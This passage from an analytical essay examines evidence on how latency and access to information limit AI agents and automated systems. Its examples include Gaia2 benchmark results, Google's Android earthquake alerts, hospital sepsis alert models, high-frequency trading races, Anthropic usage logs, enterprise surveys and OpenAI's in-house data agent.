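Froger and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle on these tasks is the models' ability to reason and plan, not the scaffold. But their results with the instant mode suggest that response time still matters a lot, because Claude 4 Sonnet reached 26.7% in that mode with the same ability to plan and only one call at a time. Parallel calls don't make a single response faster, and an agent that has to read a message before deciding what to do can't do both at once.

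### Sub-agents and the number of tokens they use

A main agent can give part of a task to a separate agent, called a *sub-agent*. Each sub-agent has its own context window, works through its own loop and returns a report, so several can work at once. The main agent has to write instructions and read the reports, which takes time and uses extra tokens. With many sub-agents, reading the reports can become the slowest part, as in Radner's model when one processor has to read all the results.

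A team of agents may score higher than a single agent because it uses more tokens. In BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-20B working alone more than doubled its score by reasoning and searching more. Repeated attempts can also raise the score. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, although someone still has to recognise which attempt was right. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers therefore need to give the single agent as many tokens as the team.

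In Gaia2's Agent2Agent scenarios, a sub-agent controls each app, and the main agent has to send it messages instead of using the app directly. Froger and colleagues varied the share of apps that had sub-agents and let the agents attempt each task several times. Adding sub-agents didn't raise Claude 4 Sonnet's score for a given number of tokens.

Llama 4 Maverick did benefit from more sub-agents, making fewer errors in its tool calls and gaining more from repeated attempts. But the comparison held attempts equal, not tokens, so some of the improvement could have come from extra computation. Sub-agents may also help a weaker model by giving it smaller tasks and less to keep track of.

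Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of Gaia2's smaller set of 160 scenarios by itself and 27.9% when every app had a sub-agent, a difference that could be due to chance. These scenarios test how well agents delegate and communicate, but the scores don't show whether dividing the work saved time.

The choice of model had a larger effect than the division of labour. A team of only Llama 4 Maverick agents completed 8.5% of the scenarios, and an all-Claude team completed 29.3%. The two mixed teams, with one model as the main agent and the other as the sub-agents, completed 16.2% and 18.3%. Using a cheaper model for part of the team would therefore save money but considerably reduce accuracy.

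### Many events at once

Gaia2 also tests whether agents can keep working when irrelevant events arrive. In its Noise scenarios, about ten random events occur each minute, such as unrelated emails, and tools fail at random 10% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of the scenarios without noise, 23.8% at this noise level and 8.1% at a higher one. A lower level did not measurably reduce its completion rate. Froger and colleagues raised the rates of irrelevant events and tool failures together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

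The benchmark filters events before notifying the agent. By default, the agent is notified of messages, calendar changes and updates to its orders, but not of new products in a shop. It can still look for the other events itself. Without a filter, every new event would add text to the prompt, whether or not it mattered to the task.

Ten events a minute is far fewer than the 60,000 in the earlier example of 10,000 sensors. If each notification took 50 tokens, those sensors would fill a 200,000-token context window in four seconds. The operator would have to filter the events or divide them among many copies of the model, which might then have to coordinate their actions. None of these experiments tested either approach. Gaia2's events are simulated and its timed scenarios last at most five minutes, while the games give each agent a single game to follow. Language-model agents have not been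 tested on thousands of simultaneous real events.

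## Field measurements of systems connected to sensors and live records

Automated systems were responding to thousands of real events at once long before language-model agents existed, and researchers have measured how some of them perform in daily use. Google's earthquake alerts take in readings from phones, sepsis warnings take in hospital records, and high-speed trading programs take in market prices. None of these is a language-model agent. The earthquake detector relies on conventional signal-processing rules, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Sepsis models calculate a risk score from a patient's record, and trading programs follow code written in advance. We can't tell from their results how well a language model would interpret the same data. But an agent would also have to get data from a source and prompt an action in time, and many of the delays and errors in that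 process arise outside the program that interprets the data.

### Earthquake warnings from phones

An earthquake sends out weak P-waves and stronger S-waves, which do most of the damage. Mint's *Google alerted users seconds before Venezuela's earthquake* gives their speeds as about 6 kilometres a second for P-waves and 3 to 4 for S-waves, so a system that detects the P-waves near the source can warn people farther away before the S-waves arrive. Japan, Mexico and the United States do this with networks of dedicated sensors, which many countries can't afford. Google's system uses phones' accelerometers, the motion sensors that also trigger screen rotation.

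*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses Android phones to detect earthquakes. While a phone is charging and lying still, a program on it checks for sudden changes in acceleration. When the program finds one, it sends the readings and an approximate location to Google's server. The server compares the times and places of these reports with the pattern an earthquake would produce. If the match is good enough, the server declares an earthquake, estimates its location and magnitude, and calculates where people will feel shaking.

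For earthquakes above magnitude 4.5, the server then sends two kinds of alert. Where the predicted shaking is weak, phones show a "Be Aware" alert, an ordinary notification. Where it is moderate or stronger, a "Take Action" alert fills the screen and makes a loud noise, even if the user has silenced the phone. As more phones trigger, the server revises its estimates and can send alerts to a larger area.

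*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, Science, 2025) assessed three years of operation of a phone-based earthquake warning system. Each month, the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes and sent about 18 million alerts, in 98 countries. In a survey of people who received alerts, 85% said they felt shaking. The alert came before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and after it for 23%. People chose whether to answer, and those with a striking experience may have been more likely to do so.

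The clearest benefit of Google's earthquake alert system is its coverage. In 2019, about 250 million people had access to earthquake warnings of any kind. By July 2025, 2.5 billion did, largely because of Google's system, according to *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025).

### Why many poor sensors can replace a few good ones

Phones make poor seismometers because footsteps and passing lorries shake them, and Google blurs their locations to protect their owners' privacy. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), the seismologist Mostafa Mousavi, who works at both Harvard and Google, says the hard part is analysing such noisy data quickly. This is possible because an earthquake shakes many phones at the same moment, which ordinary disturbances rarely do.

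Suppose a city has 1,000 phones lying still. In any two-second period, each has a 1% chance of a false trigger, and an earthquake triggers only 20% of them. A single phone would raise a false alarm about every three minutes and miss four out of five earthquakes. Now suppose a server declares an earthquake only if at least 50 phones trigger in the same two seconds. An earthquake triggers about 200, so the server almost never misses one. Without an earthquake, false triggers average 10 per two-second period, with a standard deviation of about 3, so they would practically never reach 50 by chance.

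Combining phones also gives more precise measurements. If n phones measure the same quantity, each with an error of typical size σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two phones' errors, then their average has a typical error of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 560 phones reduces the error to about 4% of a single phone's. If ρ is 0.1, the error falls only to 32%, and a million phones would hardly improve on that because averaging can't remove the error they all share.

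False alarms can therefore come from anything that shakes many phones at once. *Google turns 2 billion smartphones into global earthquake warning system*, citing the news site LiveScience, reports three false alerts among 1,279 up to March 2024. One of them began when a different warning system made many phones vibrate, according to an Ars Technica passage that a reader quotes in an online discussion of *Android Earthquake Alerts*. Both reports are second-hand, but Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) mentions "a handful of false alarms".

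A count of false alerts doesn't show how many people each one disturbed. On 14 February 2025, Google sent residents of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro two alerts for earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that seismic stations recorded nothing there.

### A well-measured earthquake

Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, studied the magnitude 6.2 earthquake that struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. Within 30 kilometres of the epicentre, 560 phones triggered, while the Turkish seismic network had only two stations. The phones detected the earthquake first because many people live along that coast. In a thinly populated region, a good network of stations would probably be faster.

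The server's estimate of the magnitude was much too low at first but rose as more data arrived. The values in the last column of the table are based on an assumed S-wave speed of 3.5 kilometres a second.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Alerts | Distance the S-waves had travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5.5 | 4.83 | First "Be Aware" alert | 19 km |
| About 9 | 5.03 | First "Take Action" alert | 32 km |
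| 12.7 | 5.82 | Both kinds, to larger areas | 44 km |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | Last alert | 60 km |

Each second of waiting improved the estimate, but it also let the S-waves travel another 3.5 kilometres and reach more people before a warning could help them. Meagher and colleagues analysed this trade-off between more data and fresher data. The timings are slightly uncertain, since Stogaitis puts the first alert for the same earthquake at 8.0 seconds.

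Mousavi and colleagues evaluated the alerts by comparing the alerted areas with maps of where people had felt the earthquake. They compiled the maps from seismic data, reports from the public and a survey of Google users. About 90% of the people who lived where the shaking was noticeable were in places that an alert reached in time, with a median warning of 56 seconds. Another 9% lived in places that got no alert. These are percentages of all residents, including those who had no Android phone or had left it switched off.

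The median also depends heavily on people who lived far away and felt only weak shaking. Izmir had more than 70 seconds of warning, but Istanbul, 75 kilometres from the epicentre, had about 5. Most survey respondents within 50 kilometres said the alert came during or after the shaking. The places that shake hardest usually get the least warning because the S-waves reach them first.

The louder "Take Action" alerts largely failed. About 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking, but only 117,000 of them lived where the alert arrived, and it came 7 to 18 seconds too late. The final magnitude estimate was only 0.16 too low, but that was enough to make the alert area too small. Most of these people had already received a "Be Aware" alert, which is an ordinary notification. The earthquake struck at lunchtime, but at night many of them would have slept through that notification.

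It is harder to tell whether the alerts prevented injuries. Of the survey respondents who reported what they did, 46% said they warned others or dropped to the floor and took cover. But people who felt strong shaking were the most likely to act, and many would have done so without an alert. Those who got the alert before the shaking were more likely to act than those who got it later, but the link was weak. The study has no comparison group of similar people who got no alert. Mousavi and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a single, highly successful event whose magnitude suits early-warning systems well.

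Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, analysed 511 posts on the social network X about the alerts. Of the 78 posts that made clear when the alert had arrived, 55% reported that it came before the shaking, close to the 50.5% in Google's own survey. Neither the people who posted nor those who answered the survey were a random sample.

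### The underestimated earthquakes of 2023

The system did far worse when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey at 04:17 on 6 February 2023. It detected the earthquake but never estimated the magnitude above 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.9 one. According to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, Google sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, although 10 million people could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. Half a million people got a quieter alert. For a magnitude 7.5 earthquake later that day, the system's estimate reached 6.3, as Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports, and 8,158 phones got the "Take Action" alert. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes.

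Google identified three causes, according to The Decoder. The server analysed too short a stretch of data to capture the earthquake's full strength. Too many of the phones sent unreliable readings. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors the system depended on. Adding phones would not have solved the first problem, because the short stretch of data biased all the readings in the same direction.

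The vibrating phones are an example of a system's output corrupting its input. Something similar may have happened at Marmara. An aftershock about two minutes after the main earthquake triggered only 1,084 phones, and the system estimated its magnitude at 4.13, too low for an alert. Other agencies estimated 4.7 to 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people had picked up their phones after the first alert, although lingering waves from the main earthquake also made the aftershock hard to measure. A language-model agent would face the same risk if it wrote its guesses into a database and later read them back as evidence.

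With better processing, the same phones in Turkey could probably have supported a much better warning. Earthquake Network, a separate system that runs on volunteers' phones, gave up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. When Google's researchers simulated the earthquake again with a revised algorithm, the algorithm produced 10 million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. But they revised it after studying this earthquake, so only new earthquakes can test it fairly.

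Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well", but took more than two years to publish the figures. Elizabeth Reddy, of the Colorado School of Mines, criticised the delay. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some governments might decide not to build their own warning systems because Google had one.

Earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 tested the system again in June 2026, when they struck Venezuela, which has no national warning system. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports Google's claim that its alerts gave 11.4 million people between a few seconds and two minutes of warning. Mousavi told Harvard EPS that videos people posted show alerts arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. One alert that users shared gave the magnitude as 6.2. This may have been an early estimate,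 but it is also consistent with the system still underestimating very large earthquakes. The total of 11.4 million doesn't show how many of the people in most danger got the louder alert.

### Sepsis warnings from hospital records

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Prompt antibiotics can save the patient, but early signs such as a fast pulse are common in people with other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run programs that check every patient's electronic record for signs of sepsis.

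A nurse enters a patient's temperature and pulse, the laboratory adds test results, and a program recalculates a risk score. If the score crosses a threshold, the program sends an alert. A clinician then has to read it, examine the patient and order treatment. A late entry in the record or an unread alert can delay treatment by hours, even if the program calculates the score quickly.

Epic, a US company that sells medical-record software, supplies a widely used sepsis model. In 2021, outside researchers published a test of the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review, reports that the model raised an alert for 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of the others. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. At these rates, about 6.6% of patients had sepsis, and in 1,000 stays the model would have caught about 22 cases, missed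 44 and raised 159 false alarms.

Researchers often summarize such results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Epic's model got 0.63 in this test. Its AUROC in other outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

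The measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model depends on when it makes its prediction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 87%. Accuracy fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Once a doctor orders that test, the order becomes part of the record, and the model can predict sepsis correctly without giving the doctor any new information. The alert then has little or no value.

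Researchers could easily make the same mistake when testing a language-model agent on old medical records. If the records include notes that a doctor wrote after recognising sepsis, the agent can find the diagnosis in them, much as a search agent can find a benchmark's leaked answers. For a fair test, researchers have to cut off each record at a time when an alert could still have changed the treatment.

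False alarms also make clinicians less likely to respond to real ones. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, as in the 2021 test, and staff chose which alerts to acknowledge at random, they would acknowledge alerts for only about 4% of sepsis cases. This estimate combines percentages from different settings, but it illustrates how missed cases and unacknowledged alerts together reduce the share of cases the model can help with.

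### Patients whose alerts got a quick response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, also reads electronic records and alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. Adams and colleagues' 2022 study covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). It included 6,877 patients at five hospitals who met the criteria for sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients.

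But the study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts didn't, and quick responses weren't randomly assigned. It didn't compare hospitals with and without TREWS.

Such a comparison can mislead. Suppose half of the patients have obvious symptoms and a 12% risk of dying, while the other half have unclear symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians respond quickly to 80% of alerts for the first group and 40% for the second, but a quick response doesn't change any patient's risk. Of 1,000 patients, 600 then get a quick response and 88 of them die, or 14.7%. Of the other 400, 72 die, or 18%. The alerts prevented no deaths, yet the difference is 3.3 points, the same as in the TREWS study.

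Adams and colleagues' adjustment would remove this bias only if the records showed how obvious the symptoms were. Busy wards could create a similar bias, since patients there may get slower responses and worse care in other ways. The comparison could instead underestimate the benefit of a quick response if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients.

Even without these doubts, the TREWS and Epic studies wouldn't show which model predicts sepsis better, because the Epic study measured predictions and the TREWS study measured deaths. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that involving clinicians in the design from the start was probably a major reason for TREWS's better results, but notes that the systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

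*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes an alert that one hospital had in its Epic software before it adopted TREWS. The alert appeared whenever a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage. An automated system therefore already had much of the necessary data, so access to records was probably not the deciding factor. TREWS changed how software interpreted the data and how staff worked with the alerts.

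### Newer tests of sepsis alerts

Epic has since released a second version of its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the first version, although the hospitals and patients were different. It still produced many alerts, most of which were false alarms or, at best, unnecessary.

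Because sepsis is uncommon, even a good model produces many false alerts. If 5% of patients have sepsis, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest, only 22% of its alerts are correct.

Repeated scoring increases the number of false alarms. A model that updates its score every hour produces 120 scores for a patient who stays five days. If each score had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, 70% of such patients would have at least one. A model can therefore look much more accurate when researchers count errors per prediction than when they count them per patient. Real errors aren't independent, since a patient with an unusual heart rate may set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

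Few studies measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies, and only three measured more than the accuracy of the predictions. One of the three was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to sepsis alerts or ordinary care. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% without. After three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. Because it used random assignment, the trial provides stronger evidence that alerts change what clinicians do than the TREWS comparison does. But faster antibiotics don't guarantee fewer deaths, and the trial took place at a single hospital.

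### Trading races that last microseconds

In financial markets, a trader can profit from information by acting on it before anyone else. Suppose a share is on sale in London for £10.00 when a price change on another market implies that it is now worth £10.01. The trader who offered it tries to cancel the offer, while others try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins. Economists call profiting this way *latency arbitrage*.

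Ordinary market data record the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts, so they don't show whether a race took place. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified races using the messages that traders had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of 100 large companies. That is roughly 500 races per share over a trading day of eight and a half hours, or 50,000 across the index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) and accounted for about 20% of trading volume, according to the University of Chicago's summary of *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. A signal in optical fibre travels 1 to 2 kilometres in that time. Trading firms therefore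 place their computers in the exchange's data centre, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains.

The average race is worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). If the tick is one penny, a race for 1,000 shares is worth £5. But because there are so many races, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Six firms account for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

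Most of this money comes from other traders. The new price would have reached everyone a moment later, so knowing it early is what Hirshleifer calls foreknowledge. In the example, the buyer gains a penny per share because the seller was too slow to cancel the offer, and the economy produces nothing extra. Traders who post offers expect to lose some of these races, so they protect themselves by charging more when they sell and paying less when they buy. Ordinary investors then pay part of the cost. Aquilina and colleagues estimate it at about 0.5 basis points, or £1 for every £20,000 of shares traded.

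They also estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. An exchange could end it by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and processing them together, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would no longer matter. The 17% was calculated rather than measured after such a change, and traders might find other ways to profit from speed. The $5 billion figure also depends on how well London's races represent those on other exchanges.

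Aquilina and colleagues set out to measure only the harm from fast trading, so these estimates leave out the social benefits it can have. Fast trading helps keep prices consistent between markets, and competition between fast traders can make trading cheaper for others. But probably few investment decisions improve because a price became accurate five microseconds sooner.

A language-model agent is far too slow to compete in these races. Even Jev, the fast model in Pan and colleagues' games, takes about half a second to respond, or 50,000 to 100,000 times as long as a typical race. An agent could help only by writing or adjusting the trading program in advance. The firm that used it might then win more races. But if its rivals improved their programs equally, each firm would win about as often as before, and all would have paid for the extra speed.

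## Usage records, surveys and companies' own accounts

Companies that use language models rarely have records as complete as the London Stock Exchange's. Most evidence about how information affects their use of AI comes from model providers' logs, surveys of managers and companies' descriptions of their own systems.

Appel and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's logs for the company, asked whether customers send Claude more information when they give it more complex work. The answer could help show whether the model or a business's own data is the bigger limit on what the business can do with AI.

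### Input length and output length

Appel and colleagues matched a million exchanges from August 2025 to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Each exchange is one request and one response. The exchanges come from customers who account for about half of the traffic through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' software call Claude.

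For each task, they averaged the length of the inputs, including instructions and attached files, and the length of Claude's responses. They then divided each average by the average for all tasks, so a task with an output index of 1.5 had responses 50% longer than average. The line that best fitted the roughly 2,050 tasks was

ln(output index) = constant + 0.38 × ln(input index)

Tasks with 1% longer inputs had about 0.38% longer outputs, and tasks with inputs twice as long had outputs about 30% longer. Differences in input length accounted for 29% of the variation in output length on the logarithmic scale (R² = 0.294).

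Appel and colleagues treat output length as a rough measure of complexity, because the tasks with long outputs looked more complex. They also reason that customers pay for every token, so they have an incentive to send only what Claude needs. If so, input length indicates how much information a task requires. They infer that a lack of access to information might limit complex uses of AI more than the model's capability does, especially in businesses whose knowledge is scattered or unwritten.

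The figure of 0.38 describes how output changes with input, so it can't support their further statement that complex tasks need disproportionately more context. That statement is about how input changes with complexity. For a line fitted in this way, the slope in the other direction is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.294 / 0.382 = 0.77. Tasks with twice as much output therefore had only about 70% more input on average. Both slopes can be below 1 because input and output are only loosely related.

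Output length is also a poor measure of complexity and doesn't measure quality. A wrong sales forecast can be as long as a right one, and a difficult diagnosis may take one line. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

Some long inputs may contain little that the customer chose to send. Appel and colleagues note that some of the exchanges in their data come from the middle of a longer session. An agent's program normally resends the earlier steps with each request, so the input keeps growing. If the first request contains 5,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000, the twentieth contains 43,000, yet the response may be a single short tool call. Tasks that customers give to agents would then show long inputs and short outputs,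 whether or not they needed much information about the business.

The argument that customers trim their inputs to save money is doubtful too, because the same study found that they weren't very sensitive to price. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 10% more were used only about 3% less. Appel and colleagues also acknowledge that some models do worse with long inputs, which could help explain why output rises so slowly.

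The largest gap in the logs is the work that customers never sent. Suppose 100 companies want an AI system to plan their sales, but only ten have usable customer records, and the other 90 give up before they start. The logs would include only those ten. They would look the same if the 90 had good records but decided the model was too weak. Logs of completed requests therefore can't show whether poor data or a weak model is the more common obstacle.

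The experiments with descriptions of company databases provide much stronger evidence than the logs do that missing context causes wrong answers. The logs show that businesses send Claude very different amounts of text for different kinds of work.

### How often Claude succeeded

Anthropic's later reports used other measures, including whether Claude completed the task. For the January 2026 report, researchers had Claude assess anonymised exchanges from November 2025. It judged that it had succeeded in 67% of conversations in its chat application and 49% of exchanges through the API.

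Claude's success rate through the API fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that would take five hours or more. It dropped below 50% at about 3.5 hours. In the chat application, the rate fell much more slowly, and a straight line through the results would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that conversation helps because users can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way.

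Users who correct Claude often supply information that their first request lacked, so this explanation fits the idea that access to information limits complex work. But people bring different tasks to the chat application and the API, and they choose tasks they expect Claude to manage. The measurements also differ, because Claude had whole conversations from the chat application but only isolated exchanges from the API, where one step of a longer job could look like a failure.

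In Anthropic's March 2026 report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks. Experienced users may have learned what background Claude needs, but the comparison omits people who tried Claude, found it unhelpful and stopped using it.

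The March report describes a change that would make a repeat of the input-length calculation harder to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, divides a job into many smaller API calls, which the classification treats as separate tasks. A long job can therefore appear in the data as a series of short ones.

### What IT managers report

Surveys can include companies that have failed to connect their data, which usage logs can't. Box's *Context* (2026), a chapter of the company's annual report on AI in business, reports that 96% of organisations consider it important or very important for agents to have access to company content, but only 36% had connected agents to trusted internal content "across many use cases". Box benefits if readers conclude that they lack such access, because it sells software for storing company documents and making them available to AI systems.

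The Harris Poll surveyed 1,640 IT decision-makers in the United States, Britain, France and Japan between 30 April and 8 May 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise Content Emerges as Agentic AI Bottleneck, Report Says*. The results were not weighted to match the mix of companies in those countries.

The 96% is a share of all the organisations, while the 36% is a share of only those using or experimenting with agents. Since 83% of all the organisations said they were running agents, those with connections across many uses made up between 30% and 36% of the total. Others may have had some connections too, because a company whose agents used internal documents for two or three purposes might not have counted that as "many". Box's chapter doesn't print the question or define "many".

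Box also reports that 42% of organisations at the "leading edge" had made these connections, compared with 17% of those at an early stage. But respondents rated their own organisation's progress, and having connected its agents to many sources would be a good reason to rate it as advanced. The comparison therefore can't show that connecting the data made these organisations more successful.

Respondents also named the largest barriers to giving agents access to content:

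| Barrier | Share naming it | Box's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy concerns | 38% | Security and compliance |
| Regulation or compliance | 29% | Security and compliance |
| Data fragmented across systems | 25% | Content infrastructure |
| Difficulty integrating AI into existing systems | 24% | Content infrastructure |
| Missing permissions or access controls | 21% | Content infrastructure |
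| Poorly organised or classified content | 18% | Content infrastructure |
| Poor or outdated content | 16% | Content infrastructure |

Box concludes that infrastructure accounts for more of the barriers than security does. The percentages add up to 104 for infrastructure and 67 for security, but respondents could choose from five infrastructure problems and only two security problems. The result also depends on Box counting missing permissions as an infrastructure problem, when they are at least partly a security problem. If they are moved to the security group, security leads by 88 to 83.

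The worry about security has some basis. In the same survey, 49% of organisations said an AI tool had shown a user content they shouldn't have been able to see, and 16% called their incident significant. Among the self-described leaders, 60% reported such an incident, compared with 46% of the beginners. Leaders run more agents and may also notice more problems. More than a quarter of the beginners either knew of no incident or had never checked for one.

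### Other surveys

In a 2025 survey by Informatica, 43% of organisations gave data quality and readiness as their top obstacle to success with AI, according to INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion article by the data analyst Mohan Krishna Mannava. Informatica sells data-management software, so, like Box, it has a commercial interest in this result.

The article also cites a 2024 survey of 1,203 data-management leaders by the research company Gartner, which found that 63% of organisations either lacked the right data practices for AI or weren't sure whether they had them. Because the figure combines these two answers, it doesn't show how many organisations reported lacking the practices. The respondents also manage data for a living, so they may notice data problems more readily than other obstacles, such as a lack of useful tasks for AI.

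Mannava goes further, claiming that most agents fail in production because of the data they use. None of these surveys could establish that, because they record what managers believe, and a manager may blame the data for a failure caused by the model, or the reverse. In the earlier revenue example, a stale link table and a reasoning error produced a single wrong figure, and a manager who saw only that figure couldn't have distinguished the two causes.

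Official statistics have no commercial interest behind them, but they are less useful for identifying causes. Appel and colleagues cite the US Census Bureau's finding that 9.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025, up from 3.7% two years earlier. About one in four businesses in the information sector used it, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. Information businesses already keep much of their work in digital form, which would make AI easier to connect. But they also write more software, the most common business use of Claude, so the difference between sectors doesn't isolate the effect of data.

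The Census Bureau found 9.7% of businesses using any AI, while Box's survey found 83% running agents. Some of the gap reflects growth in the nine months between the surveys, but most of it probably reflects who answered. Box surveyed organisations with people in charge of IT decisions, whereas the Census Bureau also surveys small firms such as restaurants and builders.

An August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that more large companies were scaling up agents than a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit was flat. Poor access to data could explain this, because an agent that can't reach the right records may be widely used without being very useful. The cost of installing agents, the time employees spend checking their work, or a delay before savings appear in the accounts could also explain it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers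 would have to survey the same companies over time and ask what each agent could reach, what it did and what happened to costs.

### OpenAI's data agent

Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe an agent that OpenAI built to answer employees' questions about the company's data. In January 2026, the company had 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. For example, two tables might both list users, but only one might include people who hadn't logged in.

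The agent draws on six layers of information:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, the links between tables and past queries |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of what the data mean and their known problems |
| Code | What OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, learns from the programs that create each table, such as whom it leaves out |
| Institutional knowledge | Messages and documents about product launches, faults and the definitions of measures |
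| Memory | Corrections that users or the agent saved from earlier conversations |
| Live queries | Direct checks of the database when other information is missing or out of date |

Every day, a program combines the first three layers into one description of each table and converts it into an embedding. When an employee asks a question, the system searches the descriptions by both similarity and exact words, and adds any relevant corrections from memory. The model then writes an SQL query, checks the result and tries again if something looks wrong, such as when no rows come back. It uses the employee's own permissions, so it can't retrieve tables the employee isn't allowed to see.

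The layers matter because some facts about the data aren't recorded in the data itself. When one user asked why connector use had dipped in December, the agent explained that a logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025 and caused OpenAI to undercount that use. An agent with access only to the table could have written a correct query and still reported a drop that hadn't happened.

Xu and colleagues say that the agent takes employees from a question to an answer in minutes instead of days. They illustrate the effect of memory with a question about how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator each day. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds. This is a rare comparison of the same agent with and without a source of information, but it covers only one question, which OpenAI chose to publish.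 The gain would be smaller on a new question, because the memory would be less likely to contain the right table.

The technology news site VentureBeat reports that thousands of employees use the agent every day and that the team estimated it saves two to four hours per query. If 2,000 employees asked one question each, it would save 4,000 to 8,000 hours a day, or the full working day of 500 to 1,000 people. OpenAI had about 5,000 employees at the time, and it is unlikely that so many of them had been doing this work by hand, so most of the queries were probably ones that nobody would otherwise have made. Emma Tang, who leads the team, also thinks the larger benefit is that people can now do analyses they couldn't do before. Those analyses may be valuable, but the hours they would have taken don't measure their value.

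The estimate also doesn't measure accuracy. OpenAI tests the agent on questions for which people have written a correct query, and compares the agent's query and results with the correct ones. Xu and colleagues describe this method but give no scores. If the team ran the same test with one layer removed at a time and published the results, readers could see how much each layer contributes. To measure time saved, OpenAI would need to assign similar questions at random to employees with and without the agent, and count the time they spend checking and correcting its answers.

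### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI's account is most informative about what didn't work, which a company has less reason to exaggerate. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), based on an interview with Tang, reports that the team first connected the agent to around 40 tools. The agent often picked the wrong tool or had trouble when several gave overlapping answers, so the team cut the number to 13.

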